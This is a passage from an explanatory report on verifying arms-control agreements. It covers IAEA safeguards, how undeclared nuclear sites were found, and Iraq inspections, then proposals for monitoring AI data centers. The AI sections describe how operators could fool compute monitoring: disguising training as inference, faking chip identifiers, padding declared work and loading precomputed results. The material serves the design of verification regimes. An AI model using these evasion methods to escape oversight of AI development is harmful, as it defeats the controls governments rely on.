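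The agency then gives B a day's written notice, with its reasons and a list of what its inspectors plan to do. The inspectors arrive during working hours, and officials from B accompany them. They look through the factory, compare the devices with the shipping records and swab the floor and the ventilation ducts. The agency has 60 days to tell B what it did, and must report the results within 30 days of establishing them.

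If the inspectors find looms and the swabs are clean, the agency can close the question. If the swabs contain enriched uranium, B has to explain where it came from. If the devices are gone and B will not say where they went, the agency has good reason to worry, but it cannot start visiting warehouses across the country. It needs evidence linking the devices to a particular building, such as a delivery record, a satellite picture or a tip from another government.

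The IAEA can spend years asking a state to explain what inspectors found. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used complementary access at three places that Iran had not declared, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at all three. According to an IAEA statement to the board in June 2025, the agency had been asking Iran to account for the particles ever since, including in high-level meetings.

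### Protecting secrets and sampling whole regions

Article 7 lets the state ask for managed access to protect legitimate secrets at factories and research centers. The permitted grounds are protecting information that could help others build weapons, maintaining safety and physical security, and protecting commercial secrets. In practice, the host might cover equipment or keep inspectors to an agreed route. A state can say in its declaration which places are likely to need managed access, so that both sides can plan for it before inspectors arrive.

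These arrangements must not prevent inspectors from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared material or activity, but the host and the agency can easily disagree about what is necessary. Nuclear inspectors have the advantage that they can check for these with a swab, which reveals little about how a machine works.

Article 9 comes closest to letting inspectors search without first suspecting a particular site. It provides for wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water or soil at many points and draw conclusions about a whole region. But the board must approve the technique and the procedures before the agency can ask any state for such access, and the board has not yet done so.

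### How the agency chooses its visits

The agency has to decide which doubts justify a visit. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes its present method, which starts with the routes a state could take to acquire material for a weapon. One route might be to take declared fuel and process it in a secret plant. Analysts estimate how long each route would take, given what the state can already do. To make these estimates consistent, experts from thirteen countries and the European Commission helped define a model undeclared facility with standard processing times.

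Routes that take two years or less count as near term, and those that take five years or more count as long term. The agency puts more effort into short routes and those that involve the most sensitive material, such as separated plutonium. It then sets a detection target for each step. For undeclared steps, it relies on complementary access in the field and information analysis at its offices. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the refined method to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

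Complementary access remains a small part of the agency's fieldwork. In recent years inspectors have made roughly one or two hundred such visits a year, compared with more than two thousand inspections. The possibility of a visit may deter secret work even when no visit takes place, but nobody can count the projects that states have abandoned for this reason.

### What the agency can conclude, and who has refused

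At the end of 2025 the Protocol was in force in 144 states. Guinea and Somalia have since joined them, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), which brings the total to 146. Some states' protocols are much narrower than the model. The treaty's five nuclear-armed members, which include the United States and China, each decide which measures to accept.

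For 2025, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. It draws this "broader conclusion" only if it finds no sign that a state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. It was still evaluating another 63 states that have both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol. For those, and for states with a comprehensive agreement alone, it can normally conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful activities.

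The evaluation can take a long time. Morocco's Protocol entered into force in 2011, and the IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for the country in its report on 2024. A state can also lose the conclusion through no fault of its own. The agency could not draw it for Ukraine in 2025 because the war kept inspectors from verifying some declared material, although they found nothing that suggested a weapons program. An inspectorate that loses track of declared material cannot give a convincing assurance about the rest of the country.

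Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria have not signed the Protocol. Brazil has objected to further obligations while the nuclear-armed states are slow to disarm, and it wants to protect its centrifuge technology. Argentina and Brazil also inspect each other through a joint agency, which they regard as a safeguard in itself. Egypt has long resisted new commitments while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 2025, twelve more states, including Algeria, Belarus, Malaysia and Iran, had signed the Protocol but not brought it into force.

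Iran signed the Protocol in December 2003 and has twice applied it voluntarily. It stopped in 2006 after the agency's board reported it to the Security Council, and again in 2021, when it was pressing for relief from American sanctions. Inspectors visited the three undeclared places during the second period. They then lost access to the declared sites too. The agency halted its verification work in Iran when Israel attacked in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). A year later, according to the EEAS statement, Iran's lack of cooperation still prevented the agency from verifying highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared.

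## How have undeclared sites been found since 1991?

Since 1991, inspectors have rarely been the first to discover a secret nuclear site. In the best-known cases, an intelligence service or an exile group identified the site, or the government itself disclosed it, and inspectors then worked out what it was for. Some dates in the table are approximate, because intelligence services seldom publish when they learned of a site.

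| What the state hid | For how long | What first revealed it | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran: an enrichment plant | About two years of construction | An exile group, in August 2002 | Proof of earlier centrifuge tests at a related workshop |
| Fordow, Iran: an enrichment plant inside a mountain | Two to three years | Western intelligence | A check of the design, then regular monitoring |
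| Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, Iran: past nuclear work or storage | About ten years or more | Largely Israeli intelligence | Man-made uranium particles at all three |
| Dair Alzour, Syria: a reactor | About six years | Intelligence, including photographs from inside | Uranium particles, and a finding in 2011 that it was "very likely" a reactor |
| Libya: centrifuges and weapon design documents | More than a decade | Intelligence on a smuggling network, then Libya's own admission | An inventory, and much of the supply network |
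| North Korea: enrichment | The program for several years, the first known plant until 2010 | Intelligence on purchases, then North Korea itself | Nothing, as they have never been inside an enrichment plant there |

Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable for finding undeclared facilities. He found no independent IAEA process for finding them that compares with its system for declared ones. He suggests inspectors are still needed because other governments may not believe an intelligence agency, which has national loyalties and keeps its methods secret.

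### How each case came to light

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, exposed Natanz at a press conference. The United States already knew of at least some of the work, according to former officials cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). Inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003, six months after the announcement.

Building the plant in secret may not have broken Iran's agreement. At the time, Iran did not have to give the IAEA a new facility's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In February 2003 it accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a facility as soon as it decides to build it. Iran renounced the rule in 2007 and later cited that decision to defend its silence about Fordow. The IAEA holds that a state can't drop the rule on its own. If an AI agreement required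 states to declare a data center only when it began operating, a state could legally build one in secret.

The inspectors themselves found evidence of undeclared nuclear work at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran delayed their request to take samples and renovated the building in the meantime, but when the inspectors swabbed it in August 2003, they still found particles of enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium, and the agency learned that the centrifuge program was about eighteen years old. Without access and sampling, the world would have known about the construction at Natanz but little about the program's history.

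Iran told the agency about Fordow in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew of it. The three countries' intelligence services had been watching the site for some time. Iran had designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges, and none was running when inspectors arrived in October.

Once Fordow was a declared site, inspectors could detect much smaller changes. On an unannounced visit in January 2023, they found that Iran had altered the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency. Samples from the plant also contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, above the declared 60 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency later resolved its questions about the particles, and Iran agreed to more frequent inspections.

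The three later Iranian sites came to light largely through Israel, whose agents took a large collection of documents from a Tehran archive in 2018. That September, Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad. Iran had emptied it before inspectors took samples in February 2019, but they still found uranium particles. Much of the suspected work at Varamin and Marivan dated from 2003 or earlier, so sampling there confirmed activity that had ended long before. Iran offered a possible explanation for the material at one of the three sites, and the agency stopped treating it as an outstanding matter in 2023, but the other two are still unresolved.

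Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour in September 2007, before it had started operating. Syria cleared the wreckage and put up a new building in its place. The United States published its intelligence the following April, including photographs of the reactor under construction, and Syria allowed inspectors one visit in June 2008. The inspectors found man-made uranium particles, but the agency did not reach its conclusion until 2011 because Syria refused further access. Syria has been more cooperative since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. EEAS's *EU Statement* to the UN General Assembly welcomed recent contacts between Syria and the agency to clarify the old program.

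Libya bought its program from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology. British and American intelligence had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 officials diverted a German ship to Italy and removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States since March, and in December it publicly gave up its weapons programs. Inspectors found that it had ordered parts for 10,000 advanced centrifuges but had assembled only small numbers of machines. They also used what Libya told them about its suppliers to investigate other customers, including Iran. Trade information was more useful in this case than a right to search, because nobody could have identified the relevant buildings from above.

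The United States accused North Korea in 2002 of having a secret enrichment program, mainly because of what the country had been buying. North Korea denied this for years. In November 2010, it showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall at Nyongbyon that its engineers said contained 2,000 centrifuges. IAEA inspectors had been at Nyongbyon until North Korea expelled them in April 2009, and Hecker doubted that anyone could have built such a plant from nothing in the nineteen months since. This suggested that North Korea had first developed the machines at another site.

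The agency now watches North Korea through satellite images and published information. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reported that work on a further extension at Nyongbyon began in mid-September and that the exterior was complete by late October. North Korea is also believed to enrich uranium at Kangson and Kusong. Satellite images can show that a known plant is growing, but not how many centrifuges are running inside it.

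In most of these cases, the hidden plant was discovered before it had made any weapons material. Construction took years, which gave intelligence services time to find the plants. North Korea is the clear exception. The first warning there was only an accusation about a program, and it didn't identify a building that inspectors could ask to enter.

### What the agency can still verify in Iran

A state's declared sites can quickly become almost as opaque to inspectors as undeclared ones, as they have in Iran. Inspectors have made no complementary-access visits there since Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. They also lost track of Iran's centrifuge production because they could no longer monitor the workshops that make and assemble the parts. They continued to verify uranium at the enrichment plants until Israel attacked Iran in June 2025.

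The agency estimated that by that month Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency's benchmark for one weapon is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so the stock is enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriches it further.

The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025. That September it agreed with Iran in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and almost all remaining verification stopped. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) counts 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran, of which the agency had recently inspected only the power plant at Bushehr. War damage only partly explains the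 lack of inspections, since 13 of the facilities had escaped the attacks of June 2025.

One of the 22 is an enrichment plant that inspectors can't find. Iran notified the IAEA of a new plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. A year later, the IAEA said it still did not know exactly where the plant was. Diplomats suspect that it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*). Iran stored uranium enriched to 60 percent in the same complex, and satellite images have shown vehicles around the entrance. Despite the declaration, the images and a strong suspicion about the location, the agency cannot say whether the plant contains any uranium.

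In September 2026, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The board had found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but had repeatedly delayed the referral to give it time to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September 2026, but no other facility. In November, the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It proposed that inspectors return gradually.

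Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, answered on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand access to attacked or threatened facilities until it condemned the strikes. He also said Iran builds underground because of those attacks, not for secrecy, as quoted in Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Protection and secrecy are both plausible motives, and inspectors would find it hard to tell them apart from outside.

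Intelligence agencies still assess Iran's nuclear activities. In March 2026, the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment. But the United States was then at war with Iran, and inspectors could not check her statement.

### Searching Iraq for weapons it no longer had

Inspectors and governments missed a large weapons program in Iraq before 1991, then kept suspecting one after it had ended.

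In October 1991, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 715, approving plans to monitor Iraq indefinitely so that it could not rebuild its weapons. Iraq did not accept the plans until November 1993. From 1994, inspectors lived in the country. They put cameras and sensors in factories, tagged equipment that had both civilian and military uses, and could go almost anywhere. The IAEA handled nuclear matters, and the UN Special Commission handled missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

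The commission made its biggest discovery through trade records. Iraq denied ever producing biological weapons, but the commission learned from suppliers that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. This was far more than Iraq's hospitals could use, and Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. Much of the work had taken place at Al Hakam, which Iraq had declared as an animal feed plant. Inspectors had known the building for years and were already monitoring it, but they discovered its purpose only through the missing growth medium.

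Iraq had lied so often that inspectors began to investigate how it concealed things. Between 1996 and 1998, they tried to search the offices of the security services they suspected of moving documents and equipment. Iraq blocked many of these visits and accused the commission of spying. American newspapers later reported that the United States had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's leadership. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years.

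Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with a new mandate and few limits on access. By mid-March 2003, the UN commission that had replaced the first one had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites had produced no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq on 20 March.

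After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group took over the search with more than a thousand staff. It could enter any building, read captured files and question imprisoned officials. According to press reports in October 2003, at least $300 million had been spent on the search, and Congress was considering a request for another $600 million. The group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed nearly all its chemical weapons in 1991. It found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles.

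By comparison, the IAEA (2025) estimated the cost of applying the Additional Protocol and monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal in Iran at €10.4 million a year. The money spent and requested for Iraq would have paid for several decades of that work. The two tasks are very different, though, since the Survey Group worked in a war zone and covered every kind of banned weapon.

### Why an absence is hard to prove

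Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present, and kept poor records. It later told the truth about this but could not prove it. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who by then led the UN commission, described an Iraqi air force document indicating that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs in the war with Iran. Iraq had declared dropping 19,500. The missing 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and nobody could say whether they existed or the records were wrong.

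An AI inspectorate could face the same problem with chips. If a state's records are 5,000 chips short, the chips may be running in a hidden data center, or a company may have scrapped them without recording it. Searching more buildings will resolve the discrepancy only if inspectors find the chips or reliable evidence of what happened to them.

A search that finds nothing should still reduce suspicion, but the amount depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a hidden site, and that their search would find such a site half the time. If it finds nothing, the chance that a site exists falls to

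(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11 percent.

A second search of the same quality brings it down to about 6 percent if the two searches don't share the same weaknesses. Looking at the same satellite images again would add very little.

Now suppose a hostile government starts out 90 percent sure. After the first empty search it should still be 82 percent sure, and after the second 69 percent. This is partly why the inspections of early 2003 persuaded so few people who already believed that Iraq was armed. Some even took the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, which made their belief impossible to test.

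### Treaties that chose between watching and searching

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and continued to assemble the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same. The treaty therefore let American inspectors live beside the plant and check departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant until 2001.

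In early 1987, the United States proposed inspections at any place where either side suspected banned missiles. When the Soviet Union showed it would accept intrusive inspections, American intelligence agencies, military services and weapons companies realized that Soviet inspectors might ask to enter their own buildings. The United States withdrew the proposal that August. Under the final treaty, inspectors could visit only places the parties had listed, and each side relied on satellites and spies to look for anything else.

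This was easier to accept because the treaty banned the whole class of missiles, so a single one seen anywhere after the elimination deadline would have been a violation. A state developing a new missile also had to test it in flight, which the other side might detect. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the evidence came from American intelligence. Baker tentatively judges American monitoring adequate in this case, though he calls the timing of the accusation ambiguous. American officials later said the flight tests had begun in 2008, so Russia had years to work on the missile before the public accusation.

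New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on long-range weapons, dropped permanent monitoring at missile plants. According to Baker, negotiators reportedly thought it expensive and not very useful. Permanent monitoring had been most useful at Votkinsk, because a banned missile and a legal one were so hard to tell apart.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead gave its members a strong right to search. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection, and its executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours of receiving the request. Inspectors may arrive at the border on as little as 12 hours' notice, but the inspected state then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. It can also use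 managed access, as under the Additional Protocol.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser has to name a place, which may reveal how it got its information, and it looks foolish or malicious if inspectors find nothing. The accused state may also request an inspection in return. Members have preferred to ask questions privately, and in Syria the OPCW used special teams and fact-finding missions instead. The right to request a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but after almost thirty years without a request, a violator has good reason to doubt that anyone will make one.

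### How complete is the list of known cases?

Baker compared the records of the main nuclear verification systems and concluded that the strongest system of each type has had no known major failure. The IAEA's strongest system combines the older safeguards agreement with the Additional Protocol. Under the older agreement alone, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities without the agency noticing.

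The Protocol's good record comes from very few tests. According to Baker, no state applying the Protocol is known to have tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material. He treats Iran as the one known case of a weapons program under the Protocol and credits the system with detecting undeclared work there. That credit is generous, since at least some of the leads came from other governments and much of the work at Varamin and Marivan had ended well over a decade earlier. Even three detections in three attempts would be weak evidence, because a system that catches only half of all violations has a one in eight chance of catching three out of three.

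His review also judges the monitoring of declared material too favorably. He writes that no state has attempted to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, but Iraq had begun cutting up its inspected fuel to do this when the bombing stopped it in January 1991.

A larger problem is that a list of known cases leaves out any that nobody has found, and we can't tell from the list alone how many those are. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to. If the world discovers 70 percent of such programs, seven known cases imply about three unknown ones. If it discovers 35 percent, they imply about thirteen.

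Baker gives two reasons to expect few missing cases. First, states want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which they get only if others know about the weapons. Of the ten states known to have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to disclose them. Second, secret programs tend to become known when a government changes or its interests shift. These reasons are fairly convincing for finished bombs, but a state has less to gain from announcing a program that failed or that it abandoned early. The reasons would also be weaker for AI, because a government could use a secretly trained model, for espionage or research for instance, without revealing it.

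The best check on the bias comes from countries where the government fell and outsiders could then look around, regardless of what intelligence services had known. In Iraq after 2003, outsiders found less than they had expected. Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004 and was widely praised for its openness, but after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011 the new authorities reported several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent that his government had kept back. The OPCW said in 2025 that Syria might have more than a hundred chemical weapons sites, several times as many as the Assad government had declared.

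## What can continuous monitoring of a declared data center show?

Most methods for monitoring a data center are still proposals. The operator of a declared site with 20,000 H100s might say that it trains models on some of them and answers customers' questions on the rest. Inspectors could confirm that the chips are there much as they count nuclear fuel. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work without any visible change.

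### Counting the chips and guarding the building

The operator first gives inspectors the floor plans and a list of every chip, with its type, identifying number and position. Inspectors then check a random sample of the numbers. If 1,000 of the 20,000 chips are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. To have the same chance of detecting 20 missing chips, inspectors would have to check about 2,800.

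Inspectors can use the chip count to estimate the most computing the site could do. The count will be wrong if the operator puts copied ID numbers on dummy chips or hides more chips in a room that isn't on the plans. Baker and colleagues suggest using identifiers that are hard to fake and visiting during construction to look for hidden rooms.

A count is also accurate only on the day inspectors make it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes filming the chips and checking everything that passes through the doors, much as American inspectors checked vehicles at Votkinsk. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt or limit AI development. Inspectors who live nearby could examine a broken seal or a blocked camera the same day.

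Cameras and guards can show that nobody has moved, swapped or rewired the chips, but not what the chips are computing. They also protect the other instruments, for example by exposing a hidden power cable or an unmetered generator that would make the readings from power meters useless.

### Measuring power and network traffic

A power meter on each server can show when its chips are busy, and inspectors can add up the hours. Estimating how much work the chips did in those hours is harder. According to Baker and colleagues, AI chips run at anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of their peak speed, depending on the job and how well engineers have set it up. The energy used per operation also varies with the type of calculation, the temperature and the wear on the chip.

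The pattern of power use gives some indication whether chips are training a model or running a finished one (inference). But Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could disguise training as inference by accepting, say, a 20 percent loss of speed. They suggest that inspectors briefly examine the code and record the power pattern while the operator runs an approved job. Afterwards, inspectors would need only the meter to look for departures from that pattern.

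Network traffic is more informative, because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results. A network tap copies some of this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with what the declared job should produce. A tap is most useful between individual chips. Baker and colleagues say that manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware there, and that taps farther away would miss much of the traffic. Inspectors also can't use encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key.

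Operators will not want to hand over this traffic, since it contains customers' data and trade secrets. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, proposes that they keep it. The tap would send inspectors only a hash of each record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. Inspectors would later pick some hashes at random, so the operator couldn't know in advance which records they would check. The operator would then have to enter the matching records into an isolated computer system, which would release only an answer in a format agreed in advance.

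Scher and Thiergart also describe a simpler method, physically limiting the network. Engineers would divide the site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text answers to customers but not the data that groups must exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors could check this by looking at the cables, without seeing any code. The drawbacks are that the limit might also block services that handle images or video, and that new training methods may need less communication.

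### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check that a declared training run took place as described by repeating parts of it. The operator submits the code, the data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. In a run of 100,000 steps, inspectors might take the copy saved at step 40,000, repeat the next hundred steps on a separate cluster, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If enough randomly chosen segments match, the declaration is probably true.

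Honest results may not match exactly, because AI hardware introduces small random differences. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. They are more worried about operators who write code to deceive the test, for example by loading results prepared in advance instead of calculating them. An operator could also hide chip time spent on something else by declaring the same work twice, or by padding a program with useless calculations that the chips never performed. Of these ways to inflate the declared work, Baker and colleagues consider padding the hardest to counter. All of them would need skilled engineers, so interviews and whistleblower programs provide a further check.

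The operator has to trust that the separate cluster will not leak the model, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has tampered with the cluster's chips. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" between rival governments.

### Balancing the account

Re-running confirms only the work that an operator has declared. To look for work missing from the list, inspectors can use compute accounting, which compares what the chips could have done with what the operator can explain:

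number of chips × time = declared work + verified idle time + unexplained time

The unit is the chip-hour, one chip available for one hour. In a 30-day month, the 20,000 chips provide 20,000 × 720 = 14.4 million chip-hours. Suppose the account looks like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training, checked by re-running samples | 8.0 | 55.6% |
| Declared inference, checked the same way | 3.6 | 25.0% |
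| Idle time, confirmed by power meters | 1.0 | 6.9% |
| Unexplained | 1.8 | 12.5% |
| Total available | 14.4 | 100% |

The unexplained time equals 2,500 chips working all month. At 40 percent of peak speed, they could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that month and would reach the EU's level of 10<sup>25</sup> in about four months.

In practice, inspectors do not know directly that the declared training took 8.0 million chip-hours. They can verify how many operations the run required, and then have to estimate how long these should have taken. One formula from Baker and colleagues is

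chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization),

where utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. At 40 percent utilization, 8.0 million chip-hours of training come to about 1.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But if the operator has secretly reached 50 percent, the same run took only 6.4 million chip-hours, which leaves 1.6 million for something else.

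Inspectors can protect themselves by assuming 50 percent, which is already common in training. But then an honest operator running at 40 percent will appear to be hiding 1.6 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors help such operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation. They also suggest that inspectors check power patterns as well as using the formula, since an unexpected gain in efficiency may change the pattern.

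Even a good account will have a margin of error, and a larger site has more chips within that margin. A 5 percent margin could hide 1,000 chips at this data center and 20,000 at one with 400,000. An operator could do more secret work within the error margin of a very large declared site than in many hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues accept that external instruments are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. That share will matter more as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

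Inspectors also need a way to deal with false alarms. Cankaya points out that a hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, but if they excuse mismatches as faults, cheats will use the same excuse. He wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn its usual errors, and to agree on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a clear finding. Nobody has yet worked out those steps in detail.

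### What is ready now

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately, according to MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report. Most methods for checking what the chips do still need development. The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024.

| Method | Estimated development time |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking their identifiers | Under 1 year |
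| Jointly monitoring the doors and perimeter | Under 2 years |
| Seals or packaging that reveal tampering with chips | 1–5 years |
| A small secure processor sealed in beside each existing AI chip | 1–2 years, plus about a year to produce and install |
| Equivalent security built into new AI chips | Perhaps 3–5 years |
| A data center that rival states trust for re-running work | Possibly years of collaboration |

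These periods start only when the work does, so waiting does not shorten them. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the specific problems they list were receiving little or no attention. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on secure processors of this kind, and a further $2–10 million expected for a wider range of hardware methods.

The newer papers are more useful for learning what work remains than for estimating when it will be done. Baker and colleagues want pilot programs first, then attempts by expert teams to defeat the methods, and only then mass production. Cankaya aims for equipment that engineers can install within weeks or months using existing parts, but this is a design requirement rather than a forecast.

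Security built into AI chips would give inspectors the most detailed view of what the chips are doing, but it would also be the hardest to trust. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology of this type. If the chips already in use prove insecure, replacing them would be expensive. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Can inspectors control the chips they know about?

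*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system in which every AI chip sits in a monitored facility. Inspectors use cameras, power and network measurements, and samples of re-run work to work out what the chips are doing. If they still can't tell what some chips are doing, the operator switches those chips off and inspectors verify that they stay off. As a last resort, the operator cuts power to the whole facility.

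This argument is strong as long as the host cooperates, because inspectors can verify that a chip is off far more easily than they can determine what it is computing. It also holds if the compute threshold falls, since inspectors monitor each chip regardless of the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitoring known chips will remain feasible at sizes where finding hidden chips no longer is.

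Their conclusion is a judgment about technical feasibility, and nobody has tested such a system against a government trying to defeat it. They leave aside legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Scher and Thiergart are less confident, and think verifying that known chips are not taking part in a large training run "appears difficult" overall, especially as training methods improve.

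Shutdown has limits. It would disrupt any hospitals or banks that depend on the data center, so governments will hesitate to demand it over an ambiguous reading. It also comes too late if the operator has already trained a forbidden model and copied it elsewhere. The host government controls the building, so if it expels the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2009, it keeps the chips and can turn them back on. Inspectors would know something was wrong, but other governments would have to decide how to respond.

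### How many sites would need coverage

The number of sites to monitor depends heavily on the size at which monitoring begins. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, including cooling, so a site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts. They cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of how many data centers of all kinds exceed certain sizes, and a count by the research organization Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Dividing that count by the minimum number of chips at a monitored site gives the largest possible number of such sites.

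| Monitoring begins at | Approximate power | Data centers of all kinds | Most sites the world's AI chips could fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | About 2,000 |
| 1,000 chips | 1 MW | Between the figures above and below | About 20,000 |
| 100 chips | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | About 200,000 |

The real number of AI sites is probably much lower than the figure in the last column, since companies concentrate their chips in large clusters and most data centers have no AI chips. But the 2023 estimate probably missed some sites, and companies have built many more since.

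In the most favorable case that Scher and Thiergart consider, inspectors would need to monitor only the world's 50 largest data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect the number to be much higher, because a developer could spread a run that needs 100,000 chips over 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. One draft agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten review would begin monitoring at just 16 H100s. It would also require owners to move their chips into monitored facilities, which would greatly reduce the number of buildings inspectors would have to monitor.

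Estimates of how many inspectors continuous monitoring would need are hard to find, but the INF Treaty allowed up to 30 resident inspectors per missile plant. With 30 at each site, 50 data centers would need 1,500 inspectors and 500 would need 15,000. Instruments could replace some of them, though people would have to maintain and guard the instruments. Baker and colleagues expect that the most precise measurements might require a separate sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

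Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the equipment only if it costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. At $30,000 per chip, the 20,000 H100s in the example cost $600 million, so the equipment for that site would have to cost less than $60 million, and ideally less than $6 million. For all 20.2 million chips at the same price, the limits would be roughly $60 billion and $6 billion. The equipment might cost more than these limits.

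### What a perfect record leaves out

Inspectors could explain every chip-hour at every declared site and still miss undeclared chips, because those chips don't count toward the capacity they are trying to explain. Undeclared chips also leave no traces at declared sites, unlike North Korea's undeclared plutonium work. If the world has 20 million AI chips and declared sites hold 18 million, inspectors could fully account for those 18 million whether the other 2 million were scrap or were training a forbidden model.

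## If declared data centers are watched, where would violations go?

A government that intends to cheat will compare its options. When inspectors make one option riskier, the others become more attractive, and some of the cheating may move to them. Criminologists call this displacement, as when police patrol one street and thieves move to the next.

A rough formula for the comparison is

expected value = (1 − p) × G − p × L − C,

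where p is the chance of detection, G is what the state gains if it succeeds, L is what it loses if other governments catch it, and C is the cost of the attempt. The table uses made-up numbers on an arbitrary scale.

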